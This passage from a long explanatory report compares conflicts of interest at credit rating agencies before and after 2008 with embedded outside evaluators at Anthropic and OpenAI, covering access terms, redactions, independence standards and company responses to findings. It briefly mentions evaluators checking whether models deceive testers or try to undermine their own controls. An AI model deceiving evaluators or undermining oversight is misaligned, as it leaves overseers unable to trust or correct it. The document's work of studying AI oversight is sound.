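Later studies suggest that the effect of competition depends on who pays the competitor. A rival agency can win business from issuers by being lenient, but it has to offer accuracy to win business from investors. Griffin and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings fell as Fitch, which also charges issuers, became a stronger rival. They also cite Xia, who found that S&P's corporate ratings improved in response to competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. The improvement was greatest for companies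 that outsiders found hard to assess.

### The case for issuer payment

Investor payment has its own problems, including that published grades are easy to copy. Bush blames issuer payment for the conflicts of interest but accepts that it solved the copying problem and paid for much wider coverage. Issuer payment also let everyone see a rating at the same time. Because the agencies worked directly with issuers, they could see confidential information that an outside analyst could not.

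Investors have conflicts too. Mandel points out that a fund buying a bond would like a low rating, because the bond will then pay more interest. Once the fund owns the bond, it wants the agency to be slow to downgrade, so its portfolio looks safe to its customers and regulators. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, adds that banks and insurers whose capital requirements depended on ratings had a reason to want high grades from the start. On this view, an arranger could shop for ratings without investors complaining, because the inflated grade suited both sides.

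Mandel also argues that the ratings kept their basic usefulness. He combined Moody's and S&P's records for securities they had rated in 2006:

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The agencies did put the securities in the right order. But people bought a AAA bond because they expected it almost never to default, and a default rate of about one in five is a disaster by that standard. (The CDO column probably covers deals of every kind, including the corporate loan deals that did much better than mortgage CDOs.)

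According to Mandel, reputation keeps agencies honest because they know that investigators will examine their work after every crisis. He adds that bond buyers partly correct for ratings shopping by demanding more interest on securities with a single rating. Buyers did demand more interest on those securities, but Griffin and colleagues found no sign that they did so where an agency had gone beyond what its model supported. Most investors could see how many ratings a deal had but not how an agency had arrived at them.

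Lucas examines the period after June 2007, when S&P had almost no new fees to win. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 but only $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and almost nothing after that. He argues that if fees were all that kept ratings too high, S&P should then have corrected them quickly.

S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds. In April 2008, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. In July, when house prices in 20 large cities had been falling for 18 months, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of those bonds investment grade.

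Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. He partly blames issuer payment, because he thinks decades of selling to issuers had allowed the agency to neglect that skill. Banning issuer payment would not restore it. He adds that if a regulator assigned agencies at random for a fixed fee, they might simply cut their costs.

Lucas worked on CDO research at UBS until 2008, so he is partly comparing S&P with his own former team. Hindsight also makes it easier to pick a forecaster who was right, although he checks the forecasts against market prices, which implied an equally poor outlook. The more serious problem is that S&P had other reasons to delay. A mass downgrade would have meant admitting that the original ratings were wrong. Moody's had faced that choice on a smaller scale with its CPDO error, and its committee left the ratings unchanged partly to protect the company's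 reputation. Lucas treats reputation as a reason for S&P to correct its ratings, but it could also be a reason not to. His test does show that inflated ratings could last for a year or more even when the agency had no new deals to win.

### How much payment explains

A rough calculation suggests that catering on individual deals was a small part of the mortgage CDO disaster. The AAA tranche of a typical CDO of BBB mortgage bonds was safe until the pool had lost 19 percent. In the records Griffin and Tang studied, the agency had added an average of 8.1 percentage points to the AAA share of CDOs of asset-backed securities. Removing that addition would have raised the threshold to about 27 percent. But BBB mortgage securities lost an average of 47 percent of their principal, so losses on a pool of them would still have wiped out a large part of the AAA tranche. Even without catering, errors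 in the agencies' models could have led them to give AAA ratings to CDOs that were going to fail.

Payment probably did more harm by keeping those models in place. S&P admitted that concern for its clients had influenced when it updated its CDO model, and an agency that raised its correlation assumptions alone would have lost deals to one that didn't. The agencies also had little to gain from finding out that their assumptions were wrong. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, so it could easily have afforded better research on CDOs, but that might have lost it business.

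Even so, firms with their own money at risk made the same mistake about house prices, including banks that kept CDOs on their books and insurers that guaranteed them. Agencies paid by investors might have had more reason to look for the error, but they would have been working from the same years of rising prices. Model error is the main explanation for the size of the losses on mortgage CDOs. Payment by issuers helps explain why the agencies were slow to look for the error and why a cautious analyst had so little power to stop a deal.

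## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

CDO arrangers paid the agencies that rated their deals. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI without taking money from either. In November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to put staff inside OpenAI for six weeks, also without a fee. But these evaluators still depend on the developers, which choose them, decide what they can see and can have material cut from their reports.

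### The September commitments

In his September 12, 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that day with his own promise of employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

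Both companies also point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while showing them far less than its employees see.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Its evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow Anthropic's decisions and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

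Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. This is the closest to issuer payment of the arrangements made that autumn. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a harsh report on a leading model might make those clients hesitate. But a firm with that many clients could survive losing Anthropic's fee more easily than a small evaluator could.

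OpenAI set out its own terms a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish. The delay makes sense when a finding would show criminals how to misuse a model, but the longer it lasts, the longer people use the model without knowing about the problem.

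### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei published his essay. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, invited METR to review its internal data. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

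On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members got company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also listed SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

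METR published its results on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The main measurement, based on Anthropic's own version of a public index of AI capabilities, showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

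S&P had also relied on a figure from ABN AMRO when it rated the bank's CPDO, but it gave investors only a grade. METR published the conflicting result and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other ways of doing the analysis, so readers could see how much the answer depended on choices about Anthropic's data.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic welcomed this result. Rapid progress is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down, but it might appeal to prospective investors. A disagreement published the same day is better evidence of METR's independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

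### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Transluce describes its agreement in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce is to spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see some of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out the company's case that its models are safe. They have to ask OpenAI for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

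OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Each team member also needs OpenAI's approval, and the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing someone, but the company under review applies them.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read it first and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if they show that a model deceives its testers. This restriction is serious because seeing a model before its release is one of the main advantages of being inside the company.

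The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. A serious finding would therefore reach people with some authority over OpenAI, even if nobody outside OpenAI saw it.

Apollo Research got more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. The team will examine training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Apollo has done research with OpenAI before, so it starts with knowledge a newcomer would lack, but it also has a working relationship to protect.

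Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and accepted that the program might satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited as its justification. But he pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

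In all these arrangements, the developer chose the evaluator. The other terms varied:

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed reporting standards when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace | "Employee-like" since October | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
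| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

### The case for deep access

Outsiders who can use only a company's public products often cannot learn the exact conditions of its tests or whether it left out bad results. Publishing everything would solve that problem, but it would also give useful information to competitors and attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should study confidential material and publish conclusions the public can rely on. Accountants have long done something similar with company finances.

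Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice in AI, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

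Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Transluce or Apollo, which would benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports their argument. METR had to tell OpenAI that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. An evaluator with an employee's access could have searched for the missing ones itself.

Deep access is not enough, though. Rating agencies saw confidential information about the deals they rated and still gave AAA grades to CDOs that collapsed. Brookings made this point about AI in the title of its September article, "In AI evaluation, access is not evidence", and asked how to ensure the results are useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

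Other critics worry about what the public gets in return. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* on the legal website Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

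### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. The report states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR was free to share the conclusions themselves, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

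METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who can't see it has to trust the interpretation METR chose.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions in the report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

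The reason is plausible. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would work against the slowdown Amodei asked for. But almost any good evidence about the speed of a company's research is also useful to its competitors, so this reason could justify removing nearly all that evidence. Anthropic decided what to remove, and it had a commercial interest in the decision.

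A reviewer bound to secrecy could check whether each cut was necessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Under the agreement between Transluce and OpenAI, a board committee is to receive a complete report. Sharing complete reports with a committee of legislators is harder, because such committees usually question companies in public.

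### The open letter's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that evaluate AI. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff from METR and Transluce. The letter calls on all leading AI companies to embed evaluators under at least five conditions.

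To be independent, evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, or have other significant business with them. No payment may depend on the findings. This rule would have banned the usual fee for rating a CDO, which depended on the result. It would allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, so Anthropic's payments to Accenture don't necessarily break it.

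**Different viewpoints.** A company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with its employees. OpenAI's four assessors could meet this condition. Transluce and Apollo will both examine whether OpenAI's tests can detect bad behavior, so each could notice what the other has missed.

**Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak freely to the company's board. A company may redact only what it must to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and must do so within a limited time. Anthropic's redactions may satisfy this condition, since an AI company's research methods are intellectual property. OpenAI's ban on results about internal models seems harder to reconcile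 with it, because it covers all such results, even those that reveal no secrets.

A company should not punish evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unfavorable report.

Evaluators should see what senior employees would see in a comparable risk assessment, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk to staff one-on-one. METR's access, as Anthropic describes it, comes close to this, but the access in the Transluce pilot does not.

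The letter adds that embedding should supplement public information and access for other researchers, and should not replace them.

### AEF-1 and its critic

The forum also has a more formal standard, AEF-1, titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

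Section 2.2 requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as team members who also work for the developer or a direct competitor, or a competitor that owns part of the evaluator.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman goes through these rules clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and thinks they leave large gaps.

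Bak-Coleman's first complaint is that the checklist asks only about current employment. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. He found that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. He also names a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then received credit on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

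Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist question did not require it to, which counts in its favor. But a less careful evaluator could have omitted them and still completed the form correctly.

AEF-1 also doesn't stop an evaluator from assessing a competitor of one of its investors, though it requires the evaluator to disclose the investor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still owns it. Bak-Coleman says there is no public evidence of whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A stake like this could make an evaluator too harsh on its investor's competitor, the opposite of the bias that inflated CDO ratings.

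In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that in turn fund evaluators. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell had similar links to a group that assessed oil companies. He objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The donors' influence could work in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports, while a charity set up to prevent AI disasters might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman maps the connections but does not show that any of them changed a finding. He replies that the appearance of independence also matters, because the public has to trust the result.

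Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report for fear that the company won't invite it back. Transluce will be in that position when it writes its first report on OpenAI, because the details of the larger assessment in 2027 will still be unsettled.

### Disclosure and removal

METR's policies address some of these concerns. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its money comes mostly from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts a large quantity of free tokens from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

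METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. In its conflict policy, it asks staff to imagine publishing all the details and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval but thinks the field as a whole would fail it.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

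Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. In the earlier example, a model had a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and a clean report from an evaluator who misses 10 percent of faults lowered that chance to 2.4 percent. If the evaluator misses 40 percent of faults (also an invented figure) because they hope for a job with the developer, a clean report lowers the chance only to 9.1 percent.

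With disclosure, readers would know not to rely on the 2.4 percent figure, but they would have to guess how much worse the true one is. Disclosure also doesn't uncover the faults that the job seeker missed. A replacement would catch another 30 of every 100 faults.

METR removes a conflict of interest by refusing employees' donations, while answering AEF-1's question about competitors' stakes only discloses one. Some rules fall between these by limiting what a person with a conflict may do. Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations that let an expert with a relevant business tie discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone with a job offer from the developer explain its systems but not write the conclusions.

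Barring evaluators with conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who understand how leading AI companies train their models, because they have worked at one. Brundage and colleagues still recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessors include such periods. But AEF-1 could adopt a disclosure period like the one at *PNAS* without excluding any experts.

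### What companies did with the findings

Even an independent evaluator achieves little if nobody acts on its work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluators' findings.

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations. They identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that involved a potential safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Within that group, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

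They found no adequate response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

Companies may have fixed some of the 86 percent of problems with no documented response, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without saying who found the problem, would count as not having responded. Some silence may be sensible, since announcing a fix can draw attention to people who still use the old version. The 25 documented responses are also uncertain evidence of influence, because the companies might have found and fixed some of those faults anyway.

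The study shows how little an outsider can learn about what happens after a critical report. Governments applied little pressure. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. A critical AI evaluation usually triggers nothing, whereas a downgrade by Moody's had immediate effects because contracts and investors' rules referred to the rating. AIG, for example, had to post collateral when it was downgraded.

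### Dependence without a fee

AI evaluators depend on a few companies, much as the rating agencies depended on a few banks. METR says it has tested ways of assessing risk with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

In one respect, an evaluator's position is weaker than a rating agency's was. An agency that lost a bank's business could rate similar mortgage bonds from other banks. If Anthropic turns METR away, no other company can show METR how Anthropic trains its models. Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for free tokens. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on computing credits from OpenAI that would have been a large expense for a nonprofit.

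But losing access would hurt METR less than losing clients hurt a rating agency such as Moody's, whose shareholders expected its profits to grow. METR's donors would still pay its staff, and it could still test released models. A public dispute with a developer might even improve METR's reputation with its donors.

Developers also have no obvious product to buy from evaluators. An arranger needed a AAA rating and knew how much extra money it would bring. METR gave Anthropic an estimate of "around twice" with a wide range of uncertainty, and no investor's rules distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Without a passing grade, evaluators have little scope to cater to developers the way Moody's and S&P catered to arrangers.

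AI companies can still shop for a lenient evaluator, but this is harder to hide than it was for arrangers. OpenAI named its four assessors before they had reported, so outsiders would notice if one of them published nothing. It would be harder for outsiders to tell why a company did not renew an evaluator's agreement the following year.

A developer that can narrow the question may not need a lenient evaluator. A rating agency had to grade the whole bond, whereas OpenAI decides which models and records Transluce may examine. Transluce could do excellent work and truthfully report no serious problem in the material it saw, even if there was one in material OpenAI had declined to show. Transluce plans to publish OpenAI's refusals, which would warn careful readers, but a news story might mention only the clean result.

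A multi-year agreement that the company could not cancel over an unwelcome finding would make it safer for an evaluator to publish one. The open letter's protections against retaliation mention lawsuits and funding but not continued access. Access is what a developer can most easily take away from a nonprofit that already has its own donors.

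## Reforms after 2010 and ratings of private credit

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, as arrangers had chosen their rating agencies. In May 2010 the US Senate voted to take that choice away from arrangers. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, left out this proposal but changed much else about credit ratings.

### Ratings in federal rules

Regulations had created much of the demand for ratings, which the law professor Frank Partnoy therefore calls "regulatory licenses". Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act sought to reduce this demand by requiring every federal agency to replace the references to ratings in its rules with another standard of creditworthiness, as CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. In 2013, bank regulators adopted a formula for the capital a bank must hold against a tranche, based on the capital that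 the underlying loans would require, the share of borrowers behind on payments, and the tranche's place in the order of losses. A bank therefore can no longer reduce its capital requirement by finding an agency that will rate the same tranche higher.

Other references were harder to remove. Partnoy's *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) found that rules still mentioned ratings widely and that institutions still relied on them mechanically. Section 939A also covered only federal rules, and the states, which regulate American insurers, kept using ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

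### Shared data and the threat of lawsuits

The SEC had already tried to discourage ratings shopping with Rule 17g-5, which it extended to structured deals in 2009. An arranger that gives data to the agency it hires must also post that data on a password-protected website, where other agencies can read it. An agency that the arranger rejected can then publish a lower rating, and investors will learn of the disagreement.

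But nobody pays the unhired agency for this work, and agencies have rarely done it. A critical rating would also annoy a bank whose next deal the agency hoped to win. The SEC exempted some deals outside the United States. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists extensions of the exemption in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017.

Dodd-Frank also tried to make agencies liable for bad ratings. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue an accountant whose certified figures in a bond's registration documents are wrong. An SEC rule had protected rating agencies from such suits, and Congress repealed it in July 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in the documents. But the SEC required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating that a sale depended on, so new public offerings stalled.

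Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended this permission indefinitely. The agencies kept selling ratings, and investors could read them elsewhere, but the new liability applied to almost nothing.

The act also ended the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, which stops companies from giving important information to selected outsiders. Agencies can still receive such information if they agree to keep it confidential. Partnoy accuses the SEC of gutting both provisions. The agencies knew that the SEC could enforce the Section 11 provision only by letting a market that funds car loans stay closed.

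### The proposed rating board

Senator Al Franken's amendment, which the Senate passed by 64 votes to 35, would have created a board to pick the agency for each structured deal's initial rating. The arranger would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others, but it could not have dropped the assigned agency for being too strict.

House and Senate negotiators turned this into Section 939F, which ordered a study and left the SEC to decide whether an assignment system was necessary. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 study considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5, and other payment methods that would reward agencies for accuracy. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC has never adopted an assignment system.

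Assignment would have weakened the banks' threat to take their deals to another agency, which Witt and Kolchinsky had both described. But it is hard to decide which agency should get each deal. A board could give more deals to the most accurate agencies, but AAA bonds almost never default in ordinary years, so a careless agency would look as good as a careful one until the next crisis. Random assignment avoids this problem but gives agencies no reward for better analysis, as Lucas objected.

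The European Union limited how long an issuer could keep one rating agency. Since 2013, issuers of re-securitizations (deals built from other securitized bonds, like most mortgage CDOs) have had to change agencies after four years if the assets come from the same originator. The old agency must then wait up to four years before returning. The rule exempts small agencies, and the issuer still picks the replacement. Banks have sold few re-securitizations since the crisis, so the rule has applied to few deals.

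### Inspections, fines and stricter grades

Most of the remaining reforms concerned the agencies' internal conduct. SEC rules from 2014 require an agency's chief executive to sign an annual report on its internal controls. They also bar sales staff from taking part in rating decisions and require the agency to publish statistics on how its past ratings performed.

The act created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to examine each agency every year. In 2012 its director said closer oversight was having a positive effect, according to the SEC. The next year's examination found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four smaller agencies had failed to separate analysts from the business side. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* covered another annual report, which found that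 an agency had delayed downgrading several structured deals so that the issuers could rearrange them first.

The SEC did not name the agencies in these reports. Partnoy objects that this protects their reputations. An investor who reads that one large agency ignored its own method can't tell whether to distrust Moody's, S&P or Fitch.

In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million and to stop rating one major type of commercial mortgage deal for a year. The SEC had found that in 2011, after Dodd-Frank, S&P described one method to investors while using a looser one. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million over an episode in 2017, when sales staff pressed analysts to match an over-generous preliminary opinion on a mortgage deal. S&P had itself reported the episode to the SEC, so its internal controls had some effect.

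Stricter supervision did not necessarily make ratings more accurate. In a 2015 paper, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Agencies gave lower ratings after the act, but they issued more false warnings about companies that did not default, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected their reputations by rating all companies more harshly. The study covers ordinary corporate bonds, where inflated ratings had been a much smaller problem than in CDOs.

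The reforms that changed behavior either gave someone a concrete act to check or removed a reason to want a high grade. For example, an examiner can find a salesperson's email to an analyst, and a bank has no use for a grade that doesn't affect its capital requirement. Rule 17g-5 and the performance statistics mostly just added disclosure, because they relied on others to act on the information but gave them little reason to.

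### Loss estimates in place of ratings

State insurance regulators, who coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), went further than the SEC for mortgage-backed securities. In 2009 the NAIC stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for home-loan securities without government backing and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate each bond's losses. BlackRock began doing the same for commercial mortgage securities in 2010. Because the regulators chose the modelers, neither arrangers nor insurers could shop for a more favorable estimate.

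The new method compared the expected loss on a bond with the bond's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose an insurer bought a bond for $100 and has written it down to $60, but the modelers expect it to repay $70. The insurer then expects no further loss, so the bond goes into the safest category and needs about 25 cents of capital, compared with more than $13 under a CCC rating.

A good argument for this was that a rating that measures the chance of any loss does not reflect the $40 of losses the insurer had already recorded. But an expected loss is an average, and insurers hold capital for outcomes worse than average. The change effectively eliminated capital requirements for these mortgage securities. By 2010 it had reduced required capital by more than $18 billion, and large life insurers benefited most.

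Insurers then became much less likely to sell mortgage securities after a downgrade, especially if they were short of capital, according to a 2022 study by Becker and colleagues cited in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). This had a benefit, because rating-based rules had pushed insurers to sell downgraded corporate bonds at fire-sale prices. The change also let weak insurers keep risky bonds with very little capital behind them. Taking the choice of assessor away from the seller did not make the rule strict, because regulators also decided how to turn the assessor's estimate into a capital requirement.

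### Why insurers want high grades

Ratings still determined how much capital insurers had to hold against most of their other bonds. These include a growing amount of private credit, meaning loans and bonds that investment funds and other nonbank lenders arrange outside the public markets. Many of these loans and bonds have a private letter rating, which an agency gives only "to an issuer or a limited number of third parties", according to the SEC definition quoted in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025).

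US life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated assets in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, or about 12 percent of their bond portfolios, according to the magazine Institutional Investor. Smaller agencies issued most of these ratings. The magazine cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three big agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000.

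A higher grade lets an insurer hold less capital. Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, and every bond from AAA down to A− had the same requirement. Becker and Ivashina had shown that insurers responded by buying the riskiest bonds within each category. The NAIC therefore adopted 20 categories, with these effects for a $100 million bond:

| Grade | Capital required before the reform | Capital required after it |
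|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A− | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | more than $3 million |

Raising a bond's rating from A− to AAA saves an insurer $860,000 under the new rules, compared with nothing under the old ones. The reform made capital requirements more sensitive to risk as the agencies measured it, which made a generous rating more valuable.

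Gschossmann and colleagues compared insurers whose existing portfolios would need much more capital under the new table with insurers that were less affected. After the reform, the more affected insurers moved further into privately rated bonds, especially if they had little capital to spare. They bought both private and public offerings with private ratings, but did not shift in the same way toward private offerings with public ratings. This suggests that they were attracted more by the unpublished rating than by the private offering.

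The researchers also compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter. Insurers had to hold about $1.9 million less capital for every $100 million of privately rated bonds than for comparable publicly rated ones. Among bonds with the same grade, privately rated ones paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest. When the researchers corrected the private grades, roughly half of the reform's apparent improvement in insurers' portfolios disappeared.

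### The Columbia and Chicago studies

In June 2026 Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School posted *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a study of more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets. They used insurers' annual filings, which identify privately rated bonds, to compare those bonds with publicly rated ones of the same grade. They measured failure by impairments, which are write-downs for losses the insurer does not expect to recover.

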